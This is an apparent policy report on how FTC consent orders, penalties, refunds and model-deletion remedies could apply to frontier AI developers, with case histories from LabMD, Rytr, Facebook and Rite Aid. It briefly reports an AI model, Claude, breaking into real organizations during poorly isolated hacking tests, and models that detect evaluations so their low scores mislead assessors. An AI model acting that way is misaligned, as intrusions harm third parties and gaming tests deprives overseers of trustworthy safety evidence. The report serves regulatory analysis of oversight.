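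*LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (Tjoflat, 2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair. The court based its decision on what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce the order. Suppose the agency told a judge that LabMD's program was unreasonable because it lacked some measure, x. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable program needs x, and LabMD's expert would testify that it doesn't. The order does not mention x, so the judge could not tell who had read it correctly. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could come back later for y and then z, and the court would end up managing the company's computers. Each time, the judge would be rewriting the order at a hearing meant only to establish whether LabMD had obeyed it.

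LabMD could have faced a civil penalty of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one. Tjoflat reasoned that a company must know what an order forbids before a court can punish it on that scale. The court would probably have accepted a narrower order. The leak began when someone installed a file-sharing program on a billing manager's computer, against company policy. An order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs would have been easy to understand and enforce.

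The objection to this reasoning is that security changes constantly, so a company can follow every item in an order that lists today's precautions and still be easy to attack in five years. Courts also routinely apply a standard of reasonableness in negligence cases, where juries decide what a careful person would have done. But a negligence verdict usually compensates someone for a past injury, while a breach of an FTC order can bring penalties without proof that anyone was hurt.

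The security clause in the 2020 Facebook order repeats the general language from LabMD's order about safeguards "appropriate to" the company's size and activities, then adds precise duties about passwords. Facebook also gave up its right to contest the order's validity. A company that has given up that right could still argue, when the FTC seeks a penalty, that a general clause is too vague to justify one. Courts outside the Eleventh Circuit do not have to follow LabMD, but any company facing a large penalty would cite it.

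### Can settlements make law?

Law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in a 2014 article that the FTC's privacy settlements had come to work like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. Courts had decided very few of the agency's privacy cases because nearly all the companies settled, but privacy lawyers read each new complaint and order and advised their clients accordingly. The FTC was also fairly consistent from one case to the next. It first held companies to their own promises, and over time its settlements came to imply some minimum standards that applied whatever a company had promised.

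On this view, an AI order could influence developers it doesn't bind. Only a few companies build frontier models, and their lawyers would study the first such order closely. If it required one developer to check for open internet connections before every hacking test, the others would probably start checking too, because the check is easy and they would know the FTC considers it important.

Critics answer that a settlement is a bargain and shouldn't count as a precedent. A company may settle a weak case because litigation costs more than compliance, and no judge hears the other side. The order binds only the company that signed it and, unlike a litigated decision, can't expose other companies to penalties. In the Wyndham data breach case, the appeals court agreed with the company that consent orders were little use in understanding what Section 5 required, but it thought companies with similar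 practices could take warning from the FTC's complaints.

Solove and Hartzog's account of how cautious companies behave is convincing, and so is their critics' account of what the FTC could enforce. But for irreversible harm, the companies that aren't cautious matter most. A developer that thinks the FTC's theory is wrong, or that the race is worth the risk, can ignore another company's settlement and owe no penalty for doing so.

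### What an order for a frontier AI developer might contain

If a developer settled charges over break-ins like those of 2026, the FTC could base most of its order's structure on the Facebook order, replacing privacy risks with the risk that a model causes serious harm. The table below sketches the main clauses.

| Clause | What the developer would have to do | Could an assessor verify it today? |
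|---|---|---|
| Safety claims | Make no false claim about tests, safeguards or incidents | Mostly, by comparing claims with internal records |
| Isolated tests | Block internet access during hacking tests and check the block before each run | Yes, by trying to connect from inside the test |
| Live monitoring | Run a monitor that can stop a harmful action | Partly. Staged attacks show some of what it catches |
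| Release review | Record the risks before each release, and any safeguards rejected | Yes for the record, only partly for the judgment in it |
| Risk limit | Release no model that could give serious help with a mass-casualty attack | Not reliably |
| Weight security | Restrict and log access to model weights | Partly. The assessor can test the controls but can't rule out an unseen copy |
| Incident reports | Notify the FTC within 72 hours of confirming an incident | Partly. Logs show known incidents better than missed ones |
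| Board and chief executive | Set up an independent safety committee and certify compliance each quarter | Yes, from minutes and signatures |
| Records | Keep test transcripts for five years | Yes, by sampling |

The clause on isolated tests would be the most useful for its cost. It addresses the failure that let Claude reach real companies, it is precise enough to be enforceable under LabMD, and an assessor could check it in an afternoon. The board and certification clauses are just as easy to verify, but the FTC would learn much less from them about whether a model is dangerous.

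The risk limit is the most important clause for irreversible harm and the hardest to write. A limit worded as "serious help" would invite the same dispute between experts that Tjoflat described. The FTC could instead set a maximum score on a named test, which a court could enforce. But a fixed test may stop measuring the danger as models improve, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that some models can distinguish a test from real use. A low score might then mean only that the model had detected the test. An assessor could usefully rerun the developer's tests and find mistakes, but could not certify that a model was safe to release.

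Facebook must report an incident within 30 days of confirming it. A shorter deadline for AI would not help with incidents that nobody has noticed. Anthropic, for example, missed a January break-in when it first searched its records. An assessor with access to the raw transcripts might have found it, and some laboratories already let outside evaluators work inside them.

A settlement can contain duties that a court would hesitate to impose, but a developer will agree to them only if it fears going to court. The FTC's unfairness case over the break-ins has real weaknesses, especially on injury, so the agency would probably get the specific clauses that cost the developer little, and have to drop or soften those that could delay a release.

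### How Rytr's order ended

The FTC can end an order early if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. It ended its order against Rytr after a year and six days.

The complaint had alleged that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive people, since the tool could write detailed reviews from very little input. It also alleged that the review service was unfair, because it could produce false reviews in large numbers and had little or no legitimate use. Company records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The case was part of Operation AI Comply, a set of actions against five companies that the FTC announced in September 2024. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

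President Trump made Ferguson chair in January 2025. That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC announced that its commissioners canceled Rytr's order on December 22, 2025, by a 2–0 vote. It was the agency's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy.

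The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argued that the complaint against Rytr had never described a violation of Section 5. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive if it supplies deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The commissioners found that none of these conditions applied. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and it acknowledged that the tool had an honest use, writing first drafts for customers to edit. Quoting Ferguson's dissent, the commissioners added that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

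They rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint did not show that substantial injury was likely and gave no evidence that any harm outweighed the benefits. They reasoned that an order that corrected no violation helped nobody, so any burden it placed on innovation was undue. They also said that treating a general tool as illegal because someone might misuse it risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

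Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the decision "a green light for scammers" in the *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr*. The FTC was still pursuing fake reviews, however. The law firm Reed Smith noted that about half an hour later the agency announced warning letters to ten companies about them.

The commissioners reasonably objected that the complaint offered little evidence of injury, but their argument about the burden on innovation is much weaker. The order banned only a service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr could go on selling its general writing tool, which is different from advertising a service that writes testimonials by people who may not exist.

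The commissioners cited no new facts about Rytr or its customers, so it is also hard to see what had changed apart from the commission's membership. Because Rytr had consented to the cancellation, they did not have to give it the usual notice and 30 days to reply. The rule they followed provides for notice to the company, not to the public. Consumers who wanted to keep the order therefore had no chance to comment before it was cancelled, although anyone could comment before it became final.

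The reasoning in the Rytr decision could apply well beyond fake reviews. Many feared AI disasters involve a customer misusing a general-purpose model, perhaps to plan an attack, and the developer could point to many honest uses. If the FTC needs evidence that misuse has already happened, it will struggle to justify an order aimed at preventing the first catastrophe. Under the decision, the agency could still act if a developer had reason to know that a particular customer meant to break the law, or if the developer had lied about its safeguards.

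### A commission that answers to the president

When the FTC canceled Rytr's order, the agency had no Democratic commissioners. In March 2025, President Trump had fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, who had both voted for the order. He told them their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities but did not accuse either of misconduct, and Slaughter sued.

The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the court had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal without cause, reasoning that the FTC's work was closer to a legislature's or a court's. Lower courts used that precedent to protect other boards too, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* explains.

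Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, overruled it. Roberts pointed out that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in its own tribunal and sues companies on behalf of the United States. These are all ways of executing the law, and the Constitution gives executive power to the president. The majority left open whether the Federal Reserve might be different.

Roberts also defended the result as more democratic, because voters know whom to blame for an agency's failures if one elected person controls it. The dissenters, Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson, argued that Congress had cared about independence when it created such agencies, and that ordinary Americans and regulated companies had come to rely on it.

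The ruling lets a president fire commissioners who refuse to bring a case or who insist on keeping an order the White House dislikes, though it did not abolish the commission or cancel any order. This could help or harm AI safety. A president alarmed by an AI accident could press the FTC to act quickly, and the next president could have the resulting order cancelled. To a company, the later years of a 20-year order now look more negotiable. A developer that finds a duty expensive may do better to lobby the White House than to argue with its assessor.

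The FTC can make an AI order harder to cancel after a change of president by having a federal judge enter it, since the agency would then have to persuade the judge to lift it. But the order would also be harder to enforce. Gray notes that when a company breaks an order issued by the FTC itself, the government can win a civil penalty by showing that a violation is more likely than not. If the order came from a court, the FTC has to seek a finding of contempt, which requires clear and convincing evidence.

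## What happened when companies broke their orders

The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek a civil penalty if the company later breaks an order. In the best-known cases, the sanction came between ten months and eleven years after the order. Where revenue is known, the companies paid between four hours' and about two months' worth.

### What a breach costs

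In January 2025, the FTC raised the maximum penalty for breaching an order from $51,744 to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2025). That figure still applies because agencies received no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to a Federal Maritime Commission notice (2026). It also covers breaches that happened before the increase, under the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*.

Each violation of an order is a separate offense under the FTC Act, and if a company keeps failing to obey, each day counts as one. In a 1981 case, a federal appeals court found that Reader's Digest had broken an order by sending promotional mailings that imitated checks. The court counted each letter as a violation, nearly 18 million in all, but the penalty was only $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter. Judges have wide discretion over the amount. They consider the harm to the public, the company's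 good or bad faith, what it gained and what it can afford.

Facebook's $5 billion settlement worked out to $5.56 per violation, which implies about 900 million violations. At today's maximum penalty per violation, the total would be nearly $48 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year. For mass-market products, the maximum is therefore almost useless for predicting what a company will pay.

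The maximum penalty for a single disastrous act may be far too low. Suppose an order forbade a developer to publish a model's weights, and the developer published them anyway. A court that counted one violation could impose at most $53,088. The government would argue that the breach continued for as long as the weights stayed online, which would raise the limit to about $19 million after a year. It could cite a 1975 Supreme Court decision that allowed daily penalties against ITT Continental Baking for as long as the company kept bakeries it had acquired in breach of an FTC order. But a developer that took the weights down after a week could argue that its breach was over, even though everyone who had downloaded the weights would still have them.

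A well-drafted order could reduce this problem by making violations easy to count. If it required the company to check the internet connection before every hacking test, each test run without that check would clearly be a violation.

A company that breaks a federal judge's order is in contempt of court, and the maximum penalty per violation doesn't apply. Judges use civil contempt to compensate people for the breach or to pressure the company to obey, for example by fining it daily until it does. The judge can also hold executives personally responsible.

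Consumers can't enforce an FTC order, as Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) pointed out in the Facebook case. They can only complain to the agency. States can sue over the same conduct under their own laws, but if the federal government decides not to pursue a breach of the order, nobody else can.

### Five companies and what they paid

| Company | Original order | Later conduct | Time from order to sanction | Payment | Share of a year's revenue |
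|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | Allegedly tracked Safari users after telling them it would not | 10 months | $22.5 million | 0.04% |
| LifeLock | March 2010 | Allegedly protected customers' data poorly and exaggerated its service | 5 years 9 months | $100 million | 17% |
| Facebook | July 2012 | Allegedly shared data against users' settings | 7 years | $5 billion | 7% |
| Cliq | May 2015 | Helped scammers evade fraud checks | 11 years | $6.5 million | Not public |
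| Twitter | March 2011 | Allegedly used security phone numbers for advertising | 11 years 2 months | $150 million | 3% |

The shares are based on revenue for the year of the settlement, except Twitter's, which is based on 2021, its last full year as a listed company. For the four companies that settled, the time is measured up to when they and the government announced or filed the deal. None of the four admitted a breach, and Cliq was the only company that a judge ruled against.

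The Google case moved fast because the evidence was in users' own browsers. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the browser's default settings would keep Google from tracking them for ads. In February 2012 Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, published research showing that Google was getting around those settings. Google settled that August for what was then the largest penalty the FTC had won for a violation of one of its orders, an amount Google earned in about four hours.

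Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target those users. Nobody outside the company could easily see this. According to the government, the practice lasted from 2013 to 2019. Twitter disclosed it voluntarily in October 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2022) imposed a $150 million penalty more than two and a half years later.

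The FTC accused LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft, of violating a 2010 order. A federal court had entered the order, so the charge was contempt. The agency alleged that LifeLock had failed to secure its customers' data and had exaggerated how quickly it warned them of trouble. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from the settlement, partly because outside assessors had certified that the company met a security standard for payment cards. The court in the LabMD case later objected to this kind of dispute over reasonable security.

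Cliq, a payment processor formerly called Cardflex, also faced contempt. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada recounts that the FTC sued in 2014, alleging that Cardflex had worked with a group of merchants called iWorks to process unauthorized payments, costing consumers $26 million. According to Orrick's *FTC reopens case against payment processor for violating 2015 order* (2026), shell companies and straw owners helped hide the scheme. A 2015 order required the company to take certain steps in running its business.

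On January 13, 2026, the FTC went back to the court and asked for at least $52.9 million, limits on two executives' work in payments, and an independent compliance overseer, according to Payment Expert's *Cliq allegedly repeats 2015 fraud with $52.9m at stake* (2026). On May 13, the court found that Cliq and the executives, Andrew Phillips and John Blaugrund, had helped scammers get around fraud detection systems and had neglected their duty to vet merchants, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026). But FTC (2026) announced sanctions of $6.5 million, about an eighth of what it had sought.

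The court stage was therefore short. Nearly all of the eleven years passed before the FTC asked the judge to act.

### Facebook and the $5 billion settlement

The FTC first charged Facebook with telling users they could keep information private and then letting others have it. In 2012 Facebook denied wrongdoing but accepted an order that forbade such misrepresentations and required a privacy program. According to the FTC, Facebook broke the order within months.

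The main allegation concerned apps made by other companies. Facebook users could limit a post to their friends, but if one of those friends used an app, its developer could often see the post too. The government alleged that Facebook twice announced it would end this access but let some developers keep it. When developers broke Facebook's privacy rules, Facebook considered their financial value to the company when deciding how to respond. The government also accused Facebook of switching on facial recognition for about 60 million accounts while implying that users had to turn it on themselves. By the time of the lawsuit, Facebook allegedly still didn't know how much data it had improperly released.

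The FTC opened its investigation in 2018, after newspapers reported on Cambridge Analytica. In July 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 for a settlement of $5 billion and a stricter order.

The three Republicans in the majority, Joe Simons, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, argued that a trial would probably have brought less. Facebook told the court that the penalty was "orders of magnitude greater" than the FTC could reasonably have won. But Facebook and the government were both asking the judge to approve the deal, so each had a reason to make it look generous.

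The two Democrats, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, thought the settlement would neither fix the causes of the breach nor deter another. Chopra objected that it didn't change Facebook's advertising business, which was the company's reason for collecting so much data. He also criticized the legal protection it gave executives. Slaughter wanted to sue both Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg, and considered the release from past claims too broad. The release covered every past violation of the 2012 order, including any the government hadn't discovered.

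Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020 after calling the alleged conduct "stunning". He had to decide only whether the deal was fair, reasonable and in the public interest, not whether it was the best available. The penalty was nearly a quarter of Facebook's after-tax profit for 2018. The FTC's previous record was $168 million, against the satellite television company Dish Network. The privacy group EPIC had urged Kelly to reject the deal, suggesting that the government should have made Facebook give up Instagram and WhatsApp. He answered that courts shouldn't take over the executive's decisions about how to enforce the law.

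A recent state case casts some doubt on the majority's claim that a trial would have brought less. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta, formerly Facebook, liable for more than 43 million violations of state consumer law in a case that also arose from Cambridge Analytica. A judge then ordered it to pay $25 billion, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). That is about $580 per violation, or roughly a hundred times the federal rate. Meta will appeal, and the law was different, so the amount doesn't prove that the FTC could have won as much. But New Mexico has only about two million people, and its court ordered five times what the FTC accepted for the whole country, although the case took seven years longer.

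### Can the FTC rewrite an order without consent?

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the 2020 order. It alleged that some app developers had kept access to users' data until mid-2020, although Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off any app that a user hadn't opened for 90 days. It also alleged that children using Messenger Kids could talk to people their parents had not approved. The FTC also relied on the outside assessor, who had found gaps in the privacy program between October 2020 and April 2021. This was apparently the same assessment that Protti, the Facebook executive, had praised.

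The changes would have barred Meta from making money from the data of anyone under 18. They would also have stopped it from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program fully complied with the order. All three sitting commissioners, all Democrats, voted to begin the process. One of them, Alvaro Bedoya, doubted that the alleged violations were closely enough connected to the proposed limits on young people's data.

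Meta (2024) denied breaking any order. It said the lapses were coding errors that it had disclosed itself, and complained that the FTC had acted just before the first full assessment came up for review. Its main legal argument was that the agency could not modify a consent order without the company's consent. At a hearing, Meta's lawyer argued that the agency would lack that power even if every allegation were correct (FTC, 2024).

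Meta first argued that the wording of the FTC Act lets the agency modify only orders that follow a hearing, and a company that settles has no hearing. It also argued that the 2020 settlement was a contract, which one side cannot rewrite alone. Meta said no sensible company would pay $5 billion to settle a dispute that the agency could reopen whenever it liked, so companies would become less willing to settle and the FTC would have to litigate more.

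The commissioners rejected these arguments in January 2025. In the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, they read the Act as covering any order issued under Section 5, including consent orders. They also noted that Facebook had accepted in its 2011 agreement that the FTC could alter the resulting order in the same way as any other. They denied claiming a power to change orders at will, since the agency must meet the same legal test as when it ends an order early, and the company can challenge the result in an appeals court.

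Andrew Ferguson, who became chair later that month, agreed with the result on these points. But he stressed in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson Concurring in Part* (Ferguson, 2025) that only courts can make a company comply or pay for a breach. If Meta was ignoring the 2020 order, a stricter order would not by itself make it comply.

Two panels of the D.C. Circuit have disagreed about what kind of order it is. The D.C. Circuit (2024) refused to halt the FTC's proceeding, which it described as the third round of a long-running dispute. It saw the order as administrative, not as a contract. In May 2025 a different panel ruled for Meta on a related point. *United States v. Facebook, Inc. (Randolph, 2025)* held that the detailed duties were also part of the order that Kelly had approved, and that consent orders of this sort are "essentially a contract". The panel did not decide whether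 the FTC could change the duties and sent that question back to Kelly.

The FTC has spent more than three and a half years trying to tighten the order, and the government still defends the agency's power to modify it. In April 2026 the government told the court that Meta had settled knowing the law allowed such changes, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing before the judge that only the court had jurisdiction over the settlement.

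Meta's point about settlements is reasonable, since a company that expects the FTC to demand more later will offer less the first time. But on Meta's reading, an order could stay fixed for 20 years unless the company agreed to change it. That would be a problem in AI, where a sensible safety test can become useless within a year or two. It would also make orders much easier to weaken than to strengthen, because a company will nearly always consent to a lighter burden. For example, the FTC canceled Rytr's order with Rytr's consent, without a court fight.

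Meta's victory in 2025 may also expose it to harsher penalties. If its duties are part of a court order, a breach could put it in contempt. As Randolph notes, Kelly warned in 2020 of a harsher penalty if Facebook kept breaking the law or violated the new order.

### Whether orders improve with each case

When the FTC settled with Twitter in 2022, Wilson and Phillips defended the agency's orders as a model that improves from case to case. The text of the orders supports their claim. Twitter's 2011 order was one of an early group that mostly required honest claims and a reasonable program. Its 2022 order borrows heavily from Facebook's 2020 order. It requires a review of each new product that handles personal information, and it forbids using security phone numbers for advertising, which both companies had allegedly done. Twitter must also let people secure their accounts without giving a phone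 number. The order counts a data exposure as an incident when it affects at least 250 users, compared with 500 in Facebook's order.

Assessments also seem to have improved. PwC had approved Facebook's controls despite the Cambridge Analytica leak, but under the 2020 order an assessor found gaps within the first year. If PwC had been as critical, the FTC might have learned of the problem with apps well before the newspapers did.

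But better clauses don't necessarily improve compliance, and Meta allegedly broke the improved order as well as the old one. The FTC also took eight years to replace Facebook's first order, from 2012 to 2020, and by then tens of millions of people had lost control of their data. An agency can learn from weak orders this way if each failure is survivable. If nobody can reverse the harm, a better order might come too late.

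Like Facebook's order, Twitter's 2022 order consists of a short court order with the detailed duties attached as an FTC order. Twitter's successor, X, could therefore raise the same question that has held up the Meta case, a weakness the FTC could not have foreseen. A California court would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, however.

### Famous breaches are not a rate

In these cases, large companies allegedly ignored orders for years, even while paying for outside assessments. The cases don't show how often this happens, because the table includes only companies the government took action against. It leaves out companies that obeyed their orders and companies that broke them without anyone noticing.

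To estimate how often companies break their orders, we need to know how many companies are under order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 101 FTC enforcement actions on internet privacy between July 2008 and June 2018. If these include the orders against Google, LifeLock, Facebook and Twitter, the breaches in the table amount to a rate of about 4%. This is a very rough minimum, because some of the 101 cases rested on other laws, some of the orders were too new for a breach to have come to light, and the table leaves out smaller cases. One of these is Upromise, a college savings service that paid $500,000 in 2017 for allegedly breaking a 2012 order.

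Undetected breaches make the true breach rate even harder to estimate. Suppose 100 companies are under order and the government sanctions four of them. If it catches every breach, four companies broke their orders, but if it catches one breach in ten, about 40 did. Nobody knows the FTC's chance of catching a breach, so the four cases could come from a system that mostly works or one that mostly doesn't.

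There seems to be no published study that counts violations across all of the FTC's consumer protection orders, but the agency could do one. In 2017 it published a review of whether the 89 merger orders it issued between 2006 and 2012 had preserved competition. For consumer protection, staff could draw a random sample of orders and check every company the same way, whether or not anyone had complained about it. This would miss well-hidden violations, but it would give a far better estimate of how often companies break their orders than a list of famous cases does.

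The delays in the table may also be misleading. The table omits breaches that the FTC never discovers, which makes enforcement look faster than it is. But companies probably correct many small breaches quickly after a letter or phone call from staff, and those cases don't appear in court records. The table is best read as a guide to serious disputes with companies that had a lot to lose.

### Years for a sanction, months for a new model

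Even the fastest of these cases was slow compared with AI development. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, about one every three months. At that pace, a developer would release three more models in the ten months between Google's order and its settlement, and 28 in the seven years that Facebook's case took. The other four companies in the table each went longer between order and sanction than the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

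An order still applies when a new model comes out, so a duty to isolate hacking tests would cover the tenth model as much as the first. A penalty for skipping it could still hurt the company years later. But by then the company might have released all of those models without isolating the tests. If one of them did irreversible harm in the second year, a penalty in the seventh would come too late for the victims.

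How soon a breach stops matters more for preventing harm than how soon the company pays. Google's tracking of Safari users ended soon after it became public, months before the settlement. Twitter stopped misusing phone numbers in 2019, though its penalty came in 2022. Courts can also move faster than the table suggests once the government has evidence, as the four months in the Cliq case indicate. If a breach is still going on, the FTC can ask a judge for a temporary injunction.

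Enforcing an order depends on someone noticing that a company broke it. Anyone can test a chatbot, so outsiders can catch a company whose chatbot breaks its public promises, much as Mayer caught Google. They would have more trouble catching a laboratory that skipped a required safety check before a release because, as with Twitter, the evidence would be in the company's own files.

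## Which AI harms a legal remedy can undo

Courts can repair a loss of money more completely than almost any other harm. If a company overcharged a thousand customers by $50 each and still has the cash, refunding the $50,000 puts them roughly where they were. No payment does the same for someone whose photos leaked or whom a computer wrongly labeled a thief. For those harms, court orders mostly limit further damage.

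### Refunds since AMG Capital

For about four decades, the FTC could ask a federal judge directly for refunds. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets a court issue an injunction, and appeals courts had read this to include the power to make a company give money back. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in April 2021 in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*. The case concerned Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans on allegedly deceptive terms. A lower court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion.

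Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that an injunction controls future conduct, whereas a refund makes up for the past. Congress had also written a separate provision on refunds, Section 19, with conditions that would mean little if the FTC could collect the same money without meeting them. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) quotes Breyer as writing that reading refunds into Section 13(b) would allow a "small statutory tail to wag a very large dog".

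Section 19 is the slower route because the FTC must win in its own tribunal before it can seek money. It must then bring a second case in federal court and prove dishonesty or fraud. The FTC generally has to start within three years of the violation.

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then the acting chair, complained that the agency had lost "the strongest tool we had" (FTC, 2021). TechFreedom, a think tank that had filed a brief against the agency, defended the ruling in *SCOTUS Restores Due Process at the FTC*. It argued that a judge can still stop a fraud quickly, and that taking a company's money deserves a more rigorous process. That is a fair point for an honest company facing a new legal theory, but a dishonest one may have spent the money by the time the second case ends. A bill to restore the old power passed the House in 2021 and died in the Senate.

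The FTC still has some faster ways to get money. If a company breaks an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, the agency can sue for redress straight away under *15 USC 57b*. Several other statutes, including the one on children's online privacy, also let it seek money directly, and a company can always agree to pay.

In 2026, Cox Media Group agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, agreed to pay $25,000 each. They had sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations near smart devices and aim advertisements at the speakers. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to conversations and that the firms were reselling email lists at a large markup. The $930,000 will go to Cox's customers. The FTC's orders became final on August 26 and last 20 years, according to PPC Land's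 *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026).

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes larger judgments over false promises about AI. Air AI, which the FTC sued over its "conversational AI", faces an $18 million judgment. FBA Machine promised buyers an income from online shops run with AI software and allegedly took more than $15 million from them. The judgment against it was for $15.7 million, but the settlement suspended part of that because the defendants could not pay the full amount.

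Unlike the victims in these cases, who had all bought something, the organizations that Claude broke into in 2026 have no purchase price to recover. Section 19 lets a court award damages to people and businesses injured by an unfair practice, so the FTC could in principle seek compensation for these organizations. But it would have to prove dishonesty or fraud, and leaving an internet connection open by mistake is neither. The organizations would probably do better to sue for themselves.

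### Deleting data and the models built with it

In 2019 Google paid $170 million over children's data on YouTube, and Facebook agreed to a $5 billion settlement, but neither had to give up the algorithms it had developed with the data. FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra later criticized both outcomes, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. The alternative, algorithmic disgorgement, is an order to delete models or algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. The FTC had long made companies hand over money they earned by deception. In Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), Slaughter explains that deleting models applies the same principle to privacy.

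The FTC used this remedy against Cambridge Analytica in November 2019. Its *Final Order* gave the consultancy ten days from the order's effective date to delete the Facebook data and any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it. The company also had to name everyone it had shared the data with and confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. It was bankrupt by then and did not contest the case, but the order also bound any successor, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Alexander Nix, its former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the quiz app, had to delete the data too, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Approves Settlement With Former Cambridge Analytica CEO* (2019).

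There was good reason to doubt such statements. In April 2017 Nix had signed a certificate for Facebook stating that the data had been "accounted for and permanently deleted". The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, found that staff had searched the servers by keyword in early 2016. Around the time Nix signed, they ran scripts to remove more data from linked databases and backups, and as public scrutiny grew they were confused about how well the deletion had worked. In several places, including Gmail accounts, investigators found data that seemed to come from the firm or from Kogan's company. Kogan had also shared some of the data with two universities and another company.

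The ICO went through 700 terabytes of material and 31 servers to learn this much, and it still could not always tell where a dataset had come from. Few FTC orders will get such a thorough check.

Deleting Cambridge Analytica's models may have mattered less than deleting the data. According to the ICO, the firm built the models mainly with widely available software, and they probably predicted much less accurately for people outside the training data. Someone with similar data could have built similar models. If the models had helped to choose who saw a political advertisement, no order could have undone voters' exposure to it.

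Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company turned on face recognition for most users without letting them turn it off, and that it kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. The 2021 settlement, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, gave the company 30 days to delete those photos. It had 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data, along with any numerical descriptions of faces made without users' consent. The company had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. FTC staff could demand records on ten days' notice, but the settlement did not require an outside expert to look for leftover copies.

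In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected personal information from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. The company paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to destroy any models or algorithms derived from the children's data. Here too, the FTC relied on the company to confirm the destruction.

A sworn statement has some value because lying in one is a crime and engineers who know the truth may talk. But an executive can honestly swear that a model is gone without knowing about a copy on a former employee's laptop. People can also wait years for a remedy. Clarifai, a facial recognition company, received nearly three million users' photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. Twelve years later, in April 2026, it certified to the FTC that it had deleted them, and it told a member of Congress that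 it had also deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from the deleted ones survive elsewhere.

Partial deletion also achieves less than a partial refund. A company that repays 99% of its victims has repaired about 99% of the loss. If 5,000 people hold a copy of a dangerous file and 99% of them delete it, 50 people still have it, and any of them can make 5,000 more copies.

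### Rite Aid and the five-year ban

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, partly because the company used poor images from security cameras and employees' phones. It sometimes matched a customer to someone suspected of an offense thousands of miles away. Employees followed customers, searched them, called the police and accused them of theft in front of friends or family. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. The FTC said Rite Aid had never tested the system's accuracy before using it.

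The December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* says the ban covered its stores and online shop. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed with them, and tell its contractors to do the same. Rite Aid itself had to show that the deletion had happened, and its chief executive had to certify compliance every year. The order also required outside assessments of Rite Aid's information security, which was the subject of a separate charge that the company had violated a 2010 order.

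The five-year ban kept Rite Aid from using facial recognition again, but it did nothing for the customers whom employees had already humiliated. It also didn't stop any ongoing use. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had given up the technology more than three years earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, before the ban expired.

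The case is still a useful model for AI products because a ban on using something is fairly easy to enforce. Cameras and contracts provide evidence of use, and store employees can report it. A ban on offering a frontier model to the public would be even easier to check, since anyone could see whether the service was running.

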